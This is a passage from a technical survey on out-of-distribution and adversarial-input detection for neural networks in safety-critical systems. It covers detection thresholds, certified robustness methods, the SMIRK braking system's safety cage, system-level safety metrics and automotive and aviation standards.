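The formula is pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In a simulation with 10,000 inputs in each set and a target miss rate of 2%, the average miss rate was 2.5% when 10% of the mixture was anomalous and 6.8% when 1% was. On six standard data sets from other fields, a 5% target gave false-rejection rates between 3.6% and 26.9%. Overstating π by at most one percentage point raised the share of anomalies caught by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false-rejection rate by 1 to 34 points.

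The method also assumes that future anomalies will come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. It can therefore set a threshold before anyone has identified the anomalies, but only after they have started to occur. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an attacker, who can choose new anomalies.

### A threshold for each class

All these methods can use a separate threshold for each class. Suppose 90% of a car's normal images show cars and 10% show cyclists. A single threshold could reject 3% of the cars and 23% of the cyclists and still accept 95% of all the images. The 2021 detector by Zhao and colleagues sets each class's threshold to accept 95% of that class's images. They computed the thresholds on test images, so the 95% holds for those images by construction and might not hold for new ones.

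In operation, the system has the network's prediction but not the true class, so the engineer should group the calibration images by predicted class. The conformal proof then applies within each predicted class. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, compare an input with normal inputs that received the same prediction and with normal inputs from each possible true class.

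The extra protection for cyclists requires more data. A limit of 0.1% requires 999 calibration images per class, or almost a million for ImageNet's thousand classes. An equal false-rejection rate in every class also does not guarantee fewer misses. If the network labels most anomalies "truck", a stricter threshold for trucks and a more lenient one for everything else would catch more anomalies. But the engineer has to see some anomalies to learn which labels the network gives them.

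### Updating the threshold from expert labels

In a hospital, doctors can examine the scans that the detector rejects, and their findings can help set the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues start with a threshold so high that the detector rejects everything. Once it begins to accept inputs, experts label all the rejected ones and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each anomaly found among the accepted inputs therefore counts as five. If the experts find 90 anomalies among the rejected inputs and two in the random sample, the estimated miss rate is 10/(90 + 10), or 10%. After every input, the system chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate plus a safety margin stays within the limit, such as 5%. The margin shrinks as the experts find more anomalies.

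This guarantee is the reverse of the conformal one. It limits missed anomalies no matter how the normal inputs change, as long as the anomalies keep coming from the same distribution.

In simulations with a limit of 5%, the experts had to label every input until the system found its first safe threshold. This took 14,167 inputs on average when 2.5% were anomalies and 1,770 when 20% were, which is about 354 anomalies in both cases. At one anomaly per thousand inputs, the experts would have to label some 354,000 inputs before the detector could accept anything by itself. (For a single test of one fixed threshold, 59 anomalies would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, if the detector caught them all. The larger number is the price of checking many thresholds after every input.)

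The lowest safe threshold may still reject many normal inputs if the score is poor. ASAT (Yamada et al., 2025) therefore also updates the score. It trains a small network on the classifier's features to separate normal inputs from the anomalies found so far, and retrains it as more anomalies are found. It adopts a new score only if it clearly increases the share of normal inputs accepted, and then recalculates the threshold.

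In tests on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 20% anomalies, ASAT kept the miss rate below 5% as long as the kind of anomaly stayed the same. ASAT accepted fewer normal images than a fixed score at first, because it needs a wider safety margin, but later accepted more. When both methods started from the energy score, ASAT's final acceptance rate for normal images was more than 40% higher.

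Yamada and colleagues also changed the anomalies halfway through. When they replaced digits, house numbers and textures with photographs that look more like CIFAR-10, the miss rate rose above 5% until the system had adapted. After a change from scenes to CIFAR-100 images, the miss rate rose more with ASAT than with a fixed score, because ASAT had specialised in the earlier anomalies. Estimating the miss rate from only the most recent anomalies helped the system adapt faster, but it also kept the safety margin wide, so the detector rejected more normal images than necessary. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach: rejecting everything again as soon as the system detects a change.

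The proof for ASAT covers a stricter version than the one tested. The stricter version estimates the miss rate only from anomalies found after it last trained the score. The tested version also reused the anomalies it had trained on, which can make the estimate too low, and it used a smaller safety margin with constants chosen by experiment. Yamada and colleagues did not test covariate shift.

Both methods assume that the experts' labels are correct. The estimate depends most on the anomalies the detector accepted, which an expert may also find the hardest to recognise. If the expert in the earlier example overlooked one of the two anomalies in the random sample, the estimated miss rate would fall from 10% to about 5%.

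## Does the rule hold when inputs are altered to cause errors?

The guarantees on missed anomalies no longer hold when someone alters inputs on purpose. Neyman and Pearson's test compares the density of normal inputs with a fixed density of anomalies, q. But an opponent can look for inputs that score above whatever threshold the designer has chosen, so q depends on the detector.

The average miss rate is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the input, because the opponent needs only one version of an anomaly to get through. Suppose an anomaly has 1,000 slightly different versions, and the detector misses each one independently with probability 1%. The average miss rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

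What matters is therefore the highest score within the opponent's reach. Researchers often define that reach by letting each pixel change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1:

worst-case score = max s(x′) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

With ε = 0.01, a pixel can change by about 2.5 of its 255 brightness steps, which is hardly visible. The opponent can alter a normal image so that the network gets it wrong, or alter an anomaly so that the detector accepts it.

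### What detectors of adversarial inputs measure

An adversarial image usually looks normal to a person, so most detectors look for traces of the alteration in the network's inner layers. One detector in the survey by Bulusu and colleagues estimates the density of the training features around the input's features. This can fail when the altered input stays close to the normal data, so the detector's designers also measured the network's uncertainty using dropout at test time, which caught some of the inputs that density missed. A classifier trained on both measures was 85% to 93% accurate.

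Another detector uses local intrinsic dimension, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If N(r) training examples lie within distance r of the input's features, the dimension is roughly

log₂(N(2r) / N(r))

The dimension is 2 if doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 4, as it does for points spread over a flat surface, and 5 if it multiplies the number by 32. Adversarial inputs tend to have higher dimensions than normal ones, and the detector combines the values from several layers.

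An input's path through the network can also reveal that it was altered. One design records where the input lies relative to normal examples at each layer, and a second network classifies the resulting sequence of positions. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for a system that estimates depth and labels every pixel from the same camera image. The monitor checks whether the edges in the image, the depth map and the labels coincide.

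Many of these detectors learn from examples of adversarial inputs. Bulusu and colleagues report that a detector trained on one method of alteration also caught similar and weaker alterations, but this is little evidence that it would catch stronger ones.

### From layer statistics to one score

The framework of Raghuram and colleagues learns from normal data only and checks whether the layers agree with the prediction. At each layer, it finds the k stored normal images whose features are closest to the input's and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts with the usual shares for inputs that received the same prediction:

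T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k·ρᵢ))

where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and ρᵢ is the usual share. Suppose inputs labelled "car" normally have 80% cars, 10% pedestrians and 10% cyclists among their neighbours. For ten neighbours, the counts (8, 1, 1) give T = 0, while (3, 6, 1) give 7.8.

The same value of T can be rare at one layer and common at another, so the framework converts it to a p-value, the share of normal inputs with the same prediction whose T is at least as large. One version multiplies the p-values from the different layers, so 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 combine to 0.001. Multiplying assumes the layers are independent, which they are not, but this doesn't affect the false-rejection rate because the designer sets the threshold using the combined scores of normal inputs.

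The framework repeats these steps for every class the input might really belong to. An altered picture of a pedestrian should look unusual for a car but fairly typical for a pedestrian. With u for a combined p-value, the score is

s(x) = log u(predicted class) − log max u(any other class)

If the altered pedestrian has 0.001 for "car" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", its score is −5.3. A normal car with 0.3 for "car" and at most 0.005 for any other class scores 4.1. For OOD inputs, Raghuram and colleagues drop the second term, because a novel object need not look typical of any listed class.

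This framework did better than five earlier detectors in almost all the tests on adversarial images. On novel classes, it beat the two detectors that also learned from normal data alone, but not the Mahalanobis detector, which had examples of anomalies.

Raghuram and colleagues point out that detectors tested only on fixed alterations have often lost most of their effectiveness against an opponent who accounts for the detector. They tested their own framework against such an opponent, who knew everything about the network but only part of the detector's design. The framework did well, but this doesn't show that it would withstand an opponent who knew the full design.

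### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A test that searches for harmful alterations can prove that a detector fails but not that it is safe, because a better search might succeed. Results differ widely for ACET, the training method that lowers confidence on the worst nearby version of each outlier. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports a worst-case AUROC of 0.880 for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as anomalies and ε = 0.01. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports 0.046 after retraining ACET with another architecture and other outliers. The search may not be the only reason for the difference, since the 2021 paper also reports that ACET's training gives inconsistent results.

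Both papers therefore compute a limit that no alteration of the allowed size can exceed.

### Bounding a network's output

The calculation, called interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with an interval. Take a ReLU neuron with two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.2. Its output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. If each input can change by 0.1, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The output is highest when the input with the positive weight is at its maximum and the one with the negative weight is at its minimum:

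highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8

lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

Both ends of the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 are positive, so the ReLU passes it to the next layer unchanged. Repeating this through every layer gives limits on the logits.

The limits are valid but can be loose. For example, if two neurons always have the same output, their difference is zero, but if each output can range from 0.2 to 0.8, the calculation allows any difference from −0.6 to 0.6. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so the method works best on shallow networks.

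If the logit of class k can exceed that of class l by at most U(k, l), the confidence in class k is at most

1 / Σₗ exp(−U(k, l))

where U(k, k) = 0. With three classes and no lead greater than 0.5, the confidence can't exceed 0.45. A detector that rejects confidence below 0.9 would then reject the anomaly and every version of it within the allowed distance.

### The price of a guarantee

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep this upper limit low on outlier images, a method they call GOOD. They measured the result with a guaranteed AUROC, computed from the upper limit on each anomaly's confidence instead of the confidence itself. Altering those anomalies within the allowed distance cannot push the AUROC below this figure.

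The method worked very well when house numbers were the normal data. With ε = 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was between 0.973 and 0.998, depending on the anomalies, and accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training. CIFAR-10 was harder. The table shows the results when training applied the upper limit to only some of the outliers and used the ordinary confidence for the rest. The anomalies are CIFAR-100 photographs, and ε is 0.01.

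| Outliers trained with the upper limit | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered anomalies | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0 |
| 20% | 88.5% | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| 60% | 90.2% | 0.886 | 0.349 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 |

A stronger guarantee made ordinary detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this happened because their outliers still included some objects from CIFAR-10's classes, so the network couldn't lower its confidence on the outliers without also lowering it on normal images.

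Accuracy hardly changed within the table, but all these networks have the relatively shallow design that the bounds require. Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by bounding only a small second network. Their detector, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with this network's estimate, r(x), of the probability that the input is normal:

pₖ(x) = r(x)·pₖ(x | normal) + (1 − r(x))/K

If interval bounds show that r can't exceed R near an anomaly, the final confidence can't exceed R + (1 − R)/K, even if the classifier is certain. With R = 0.3 and K = 10 classes, the limit is 0.37. The classifier can therefore have any architecture.

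The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as anomalies and ε = 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered anomalies | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 |

ProoD gave this guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection. The guarantee was much weaker when CIFAR-100 was the normal data, at 0.197 with house numbers as anomalies. For a network trained on larger photographs of animals, it was 0.575 with flowers as anomalies and 0.674 with aircraft.

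ProoD also deals with the high confidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. The second network's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU features it receives can't be negative, so if any feature keeps growing as the input moves away, r(x) falls towards zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked.

### What the guarantees leave open

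A guaranteed AUROC near 0.5 is weak by itself, because random scores would give the same figure however the inputs were altered. ProoD improves on random scores by also detecting unaltered anomalies well.

The figure also doesn't limit the miss rate at a chosen threshold. Suppose every anomaly can be altered until its confidence exceeds that of 47% of normal images. The worst-case AUROC is 0.53, but a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images would accept all the altered anomalies. In general, if G is the guaranteed AUROC and the threshold accepts 95% of normal images, all one can conclude is that

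miss rate ≤ (1 − G) / 0.05

This limit on the miss rate is useful only if G is above 0.95. For the house-number network, a G of 0.998 limits the miss rate to 4%, but a G of 0.973 limits it only to 54%. Meinke and colleagues report that on their harder data sets no method, including ProoD, gave a useful limit.

These guarantees also cover only small changes to each pixel, and only changes to anomalies. They don't apply to a sticker on a road sign, or to a slightly altered picture of a pedestrian that the network labels "car". If the detector already accepts an anomaly before it is altered, the guarantees don't help.

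### Work since then

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, removed the need for a special architecture or extra training. Their guarantee holds for changes up to a set total (Euclidean) size, instead of a set size at each pixel.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) addresses altered normal inputs using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5. For most networks, a practical detector has to estimate the constant. If the estimate is 5 but the true value is 8, the same move could change the output by 0.8, and the guaranteed limit of 0.5 no longer holds.

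A detector can also keep its guarantee on false rejections while missing almost all anomalies. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from unlabelled inputs, and proves a limit on their false-rejection rate that holds even when anomalies are altered. In a test with such anomalies, the share caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

Other recent work improves detection without offering a guarantee. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score 25 noisy copies of each input. They take the median score, M, and the typical deviation from it, D, on the view that scores vary more around anomalies. If M is above a limit t that 95% of normal images exceed, the final score is

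s(x) = t + (M − t)·(1 + λ/D)

and otherwise it is M. With t = 0.5, λ = 0.05 and M = 0.8, an input with D = 0.01 scores 2.3 and one with D = 0.1 scores 0.95.

In tests on CIFAR-10, when anomalies were altered by up to 4/255 per pixel to look normal, the best version missed 60.5% of them and the softmax maximum missed 99.3%. At 8/255, they missed 82.0% and almost 100%, respectively. The alterations targeted the underlying score, so these results may understate how well an attacker could evade the complete detector.

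### Credit in a safety argument

Stoica and colleagues call their detector a "first-line defence" that engineers can add without retraining. Schotschneider and colleagues likewise see monitors as a complement to rigorous testing before deployment. Bitterwolf and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a network needs provable guarantees, not just empirical checks, before it can be trusted with high-stakes decisions.

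The two positions conflict less once developers separate accidental errors from deliberately caused ones in the safety case. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs and the detector catches 90% of these errors in tests. For accidental errors under the tested conditions, the developers can claim that about 0.1% of inputs lead to an undetected error. They can't claim the same tenfold reduction for deliberately altered inputs, because an opponent may find some that the detector always accepts. Without a guarantee that covers altered inputs, the developers should assume that the detector catches none of them.

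The detector may still be worth running if its false rejections do no harm, because it can stop careless or copied alterations. A guarantee justifies more trust in the detector only if the guarantee limits the miss rate at the threshold in use, for alterations an opponent could really make. The results on house numbers come closest to this, but they cover only small pixel changes to the anomalies tested. These guarantees justify almost no trust in a detector for a car's camera, because someone can paint the road or put a sticker on a sign.

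## What a rejection achieves in a working system

Whether a false rejection does harm depends on the fallback, which is what the system does instead of acting on the network's answer. A factory robot can usually stop where it is. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors will fall on whatever is below it. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a radiologist, but the radiologist then has less time for other patients.

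Suppose that right answers do no harm, wrong answers cause harm with probability w, and the fallback causes harm with probability d. If a share g of the rejected answers were wrong, acting on them all would have caused harm with probability w·g. Rejecting them therefore makes the system safer only if

d < w·g

In the earlier example with 400 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, g is 0.8%. If one wrong answer in ten leads to an accident, the fallback must cause fewer than one accident in about 1,250 uses. If half of the alarms were real, the limit would be one accident in 20 uses.

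### SMIRK's safety cage

A safety cage is a set of checks around a network that can block its output before the rest of the system acts on it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe one in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that they built and tested in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct that part of the image, and SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too large. A few simple rules then check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

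In SMIRK, a rejection cancels the braking and leaves the car to its driver. Borg and colleagues chose this fallback after comparing two hazards. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. They therefore required SMIRK to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, making the network responsible for triggering that braking and the autoencoder for preventing any other.

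The autoencoder first received the whole image. It reacted to nightfall and heavy fog, but hardly to a strange object in the road, because the background made up most of the image. It then received only the area around the detected object. The threshold was set to reject about as many validation images as there were known anomalies, which were pictures of cylinders. Within 10 metres the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, so it was switched off at that range.

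The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives the results for images within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

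The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, and adding the autoencoder brings it well within that limit. But the autoencoder also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker and only 13 were of the woman. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder may have worked as designed by rejecting someone who looked different from them.

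As the last row shows, SMIRK with the autoencoder fails its written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs. It meets only the looser limit of 3% that Borg and colleagues used to check the results.

The autoencoder removed 307 false detections and lost nine times as many correct ones, but this ratio depends on the mix of test images, 96% of which showed a pedestrian. About half of the 330 false detections were pyramids, and the rest were mostly badly placed boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right. The network therefore detected a pedestrian in roughly 2.8% of the images without one, and the autoencoder rejected 1.8% of correct detections. If the radar picked up ten objects like the pyramids for every pedestrian, the autoencoder would prevent about 15 false detections for each correct one it lost.

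Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system. SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In 13 further scenarios, which used simple shapes instead of pedestrians, SMIRK never braked. The results are encouraging, but only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the construction worker. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of real situations, a system that fails to brake in 11% of such situations would brake in all 25 one time in twenty.

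### Measuring safety and availability

Some of the researchers who argued that monitors should catch errors rather than unfamiliar inputs also proposed measures for the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give each decision a safety value, S, for how safe its consequences are, and a mission value, M, for how far it helps the system do its job. They then compute three averages:

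safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(network alone)

residual hazard = average of S(perfect network) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = average of M(network alone) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that the network would cause without a monitor. Take 100 decisions and assume at first that the fallback is perfectly safe:

| Outcome | Decisions | S, network alone | S, with monitor | M, network alone | M, with monitor |
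|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.05. If the fallback's safety value is only 0.8, the same eleven rejections produce a safety gain of 0.038, because the six caught errors add 4.8 and the five false rejections subtract 1. If the value is 0.4, the same rejections produce a safety gain of −0.006, and the system would be safer without the monitor.

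Guerin and colleagues tested two systems and gave each two scores, one for whether the monitor caught the network's errors and one for what happened to the system. Neither monitor used an OOD score, but the comparison would apply to one that did.

| System | What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | each prediction | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
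| Car | accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | each possible landing site | 0.805 | 0.195 | not relevant |
| Drone | the site chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not relevant |

In the driving simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while fog, glare or a camera fault disturbs the image. The monitor checks the image's contrast and whether detected objects appear too suddenly. It removed about three quarters of the hazard when scored on predictions, with little downside. But in the 53 simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, partly because the car never moved again after an alarm. The simulation also let the car stop instantly and counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so it left out the danger of being hit from behind.

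The drone has to make an emergency landing in a city after losing track of its position. A network labels a low-resolution image, and the drone looks for areas without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each candidate area again at full resolution and rejects any area where it finds a forbidden pixel. If no area passes, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues scored each area separately, but only a third when they scored the landing site. Rejecting a good area does no harm if another is available, but if it was the only one, the drone comes down by parachute, possibly onto a road. The monitor therefore made the landing more dangerous on some images.

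Later studies, including *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), have used the same three measures. Dario and colleagues applied them to a camera-based network for guiding aircraft landings, which made errors on about 20% of the test images. Their combined monitors for the design domain, unfamiliar inputs and likely errors correctly rejected about half of the error sources, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If that measure counts only images the network had handled correctly, the monitors rejected about three correct outputs for every error they stopped.

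### Errors in consecutive frames

Tests of a camera network usually count errors by frame, but a car needs to avoid people. Suppose a car meets 10,000 pedestrians, sees each in 20 frames, and misses 2% of the 200,000 frames. The 4,000 misses could be single frames of 4,000 different pedestrians, all of whom the car sees a tenth of a second later, or all 20 frames of 200 pedestrians, whom the car never sees.

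Real errors tend towards the second pattern because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light. SMIRK's results show how strong the effect is. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed 1.95% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If p is the miss rate and misses were independent, the chance of two or more in five frames would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

or about 0.4%. The measured figure was 2.3%, six times as high. For the network alone, it was almost 70 times as high as independence would predict. An engineer who multiplies per-frame miss rates together will therefore greatly overstate the safety of the system.

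False alarms also come in runs, but this can reduce how often the system has to respond. If the 5,400 false alarms an hour in the earlier example came in runs of 90, the car would have to respond only 60 times an hour.

Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in every later frame. This prevents late braking for a cone that briefly looks like a person. But it also means that a single false rejection of a pedestrian before braking begins stops SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian at all.

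### Combining scores over time

A monitor can instead average the scores of the last k frames and compare the average with the threshold:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂ + … + sₜ₋ₖ) / k

Averaging scores over several frames keeps one odd frame from triggering an alarm. If the scores varied independently, averaging ten frames would reduce their standard deviation by 68%. If the scores of every pair of frames had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 9%. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the score drops from 0 to −4 and the threshold is −2, the ten-frame average falls below the threshold only after six anomalous frames.

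Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used such an average in SelfOracle, which monitors networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images and tries to predict crashes. A car can take a bend in many ways, so no single steering angle is clearly right or wrong. They therefore counted only collisions and departures from the road as failures. They trained an autoencoder on normal drives, fitted a gamma distribution to its reconstruction errors and set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate.

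They then recorded 72 drives with three steering networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and with darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash. At the top speed of 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 54 metres in four seconds. The table gives the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most crashes at the 5% setting.

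| Intended false-alarm rate | Crashes predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. These rates are shares of three-second windows. An hour contains 1,200 windows, so 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour and 0.2% means about two. Fewer than a third of the alarms in altered conditions came before a crash. Many of the others came in rain or darkness that the car happened to handle, and a designer who wants to reject all untested conditions might not call them false.

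The monitor did almost as well when it had to give six seconds' warning. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they changed the weather gradually. The images were therefore already unusual long before the car left the road, which would not be the case if a child suddenly ran into the road.

The monitor ran on recorded drives, so its alarms never changed what the car did, and the study can't show how many crashes a fallback would have prevented. The study describes false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous, while Borg and colleagues rate needless braking as potentially fatal. Both can be right, since asking a driver to take over is very different from braking at full power. The follow-up study *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes reconstruction error as only a proxy for the network's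 true uncertainty.

### Passing images to a clinician

In a hospital, the fallback is often a person, who can make mistakes and has limited time. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans a day and gets 40 wrong. The detector rejects 100 scans, including 25 of the 40, and a radiologist spends three minutes on each. This takes five hours, instead of the 50 needed to read every scan. If the radiologist gets 8% of the rejected scans wrong, total errors fall from 40 to 23, with 8 among the rejected scans and 15 among the accepted ones.

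Now suppose a new scanner changes the look of the images. The network still makes 40 errors, but the detector rejects 400 scans, including 30 of the 40. The radiologist's work rises to 20 hours. At the same error rate of 8%, the radiologist makes 32 errors, and the 10 that the detector accepted bring the total to 42, two more than with no detector. The network was wrong on only 7.5% of the rejected scans, which is below the radiologist's 8%, so handing them over no longer reduces errors. If the hospital can spare only five hours, each scan gets 45 seconds, and the radiologist will probably make more mistakes.

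A hospital should therefore measure how accurate its clinicians are on rejected scans and limit how many the detector can send them each day. It also needs a plan for days when rejections exceed the limit, such as reading the most urgent scans first or taking the network out of use.

### What the rules ask for

Two ISO documents cover this problem in road vehicles. One of them, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as when a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. Borg and colleagues summarise a draft of it as a cycle in which developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known hazardous scenarios, and then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. Adding a detector could be one such change. The draft excludes deliberate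 attacks.

The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that developers can use to argue convincingly that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. An August 2024 draft has one section on metrics and threshold design and another on protective measures in the system's architecture. Developers still have to argue that their own detector and threshold are good enough.

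The rules for aircraft are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications are meant to maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI into more areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers OOD detection under safety assessment and in a case study of a system that spots other aircraft by camera.

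### Detectors as safety evidence

The argument for counting a detector as safety evidence is that no single test can show a system to be safe. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* interprets ISO/PAS 8800 this way and lists runtime safeguards alongside requirements, data sets, test results and monitoring in operation. Borg and colleagues rely more heavily on the detector, because SMIRK would fail one of its requirements without the autoencoder. They built their safety case with AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and had the network tested by engineers who hadn't developed it. They also recorded the autoencoder's weakness at close range in a log of known faults.

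The case against relying on detectors is that they make too many errors. *TERMon* objected that safety-critical devices can't tolerate false-alarm rates well above 1%, and SMIRK's autoencoder rejected 1.8% of correct detections. SMIRK's anomalies were also unusually simple. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated road contains only what they put there, so the autoencoder's rejection of every cube and pyramid is weak evidence of how it would handle a dog or a shop-window dummy.

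No single limit on a detector's error rate suits every system, because the same rate can be acceptable with one fallback and dangerous with another. Developers can count a detector as evidence of safety if they measure the harm with and without it in the complete system and list its false rejections among the hazards. For SMIRK, they would claim fewer needless stops for objects like those tested and accept more missed pedestrians, assuming that an attentive driver will brake for them. In a driverless car, the autoencoder would have the same error rates, but there would be no driver to brake for the construction worker.
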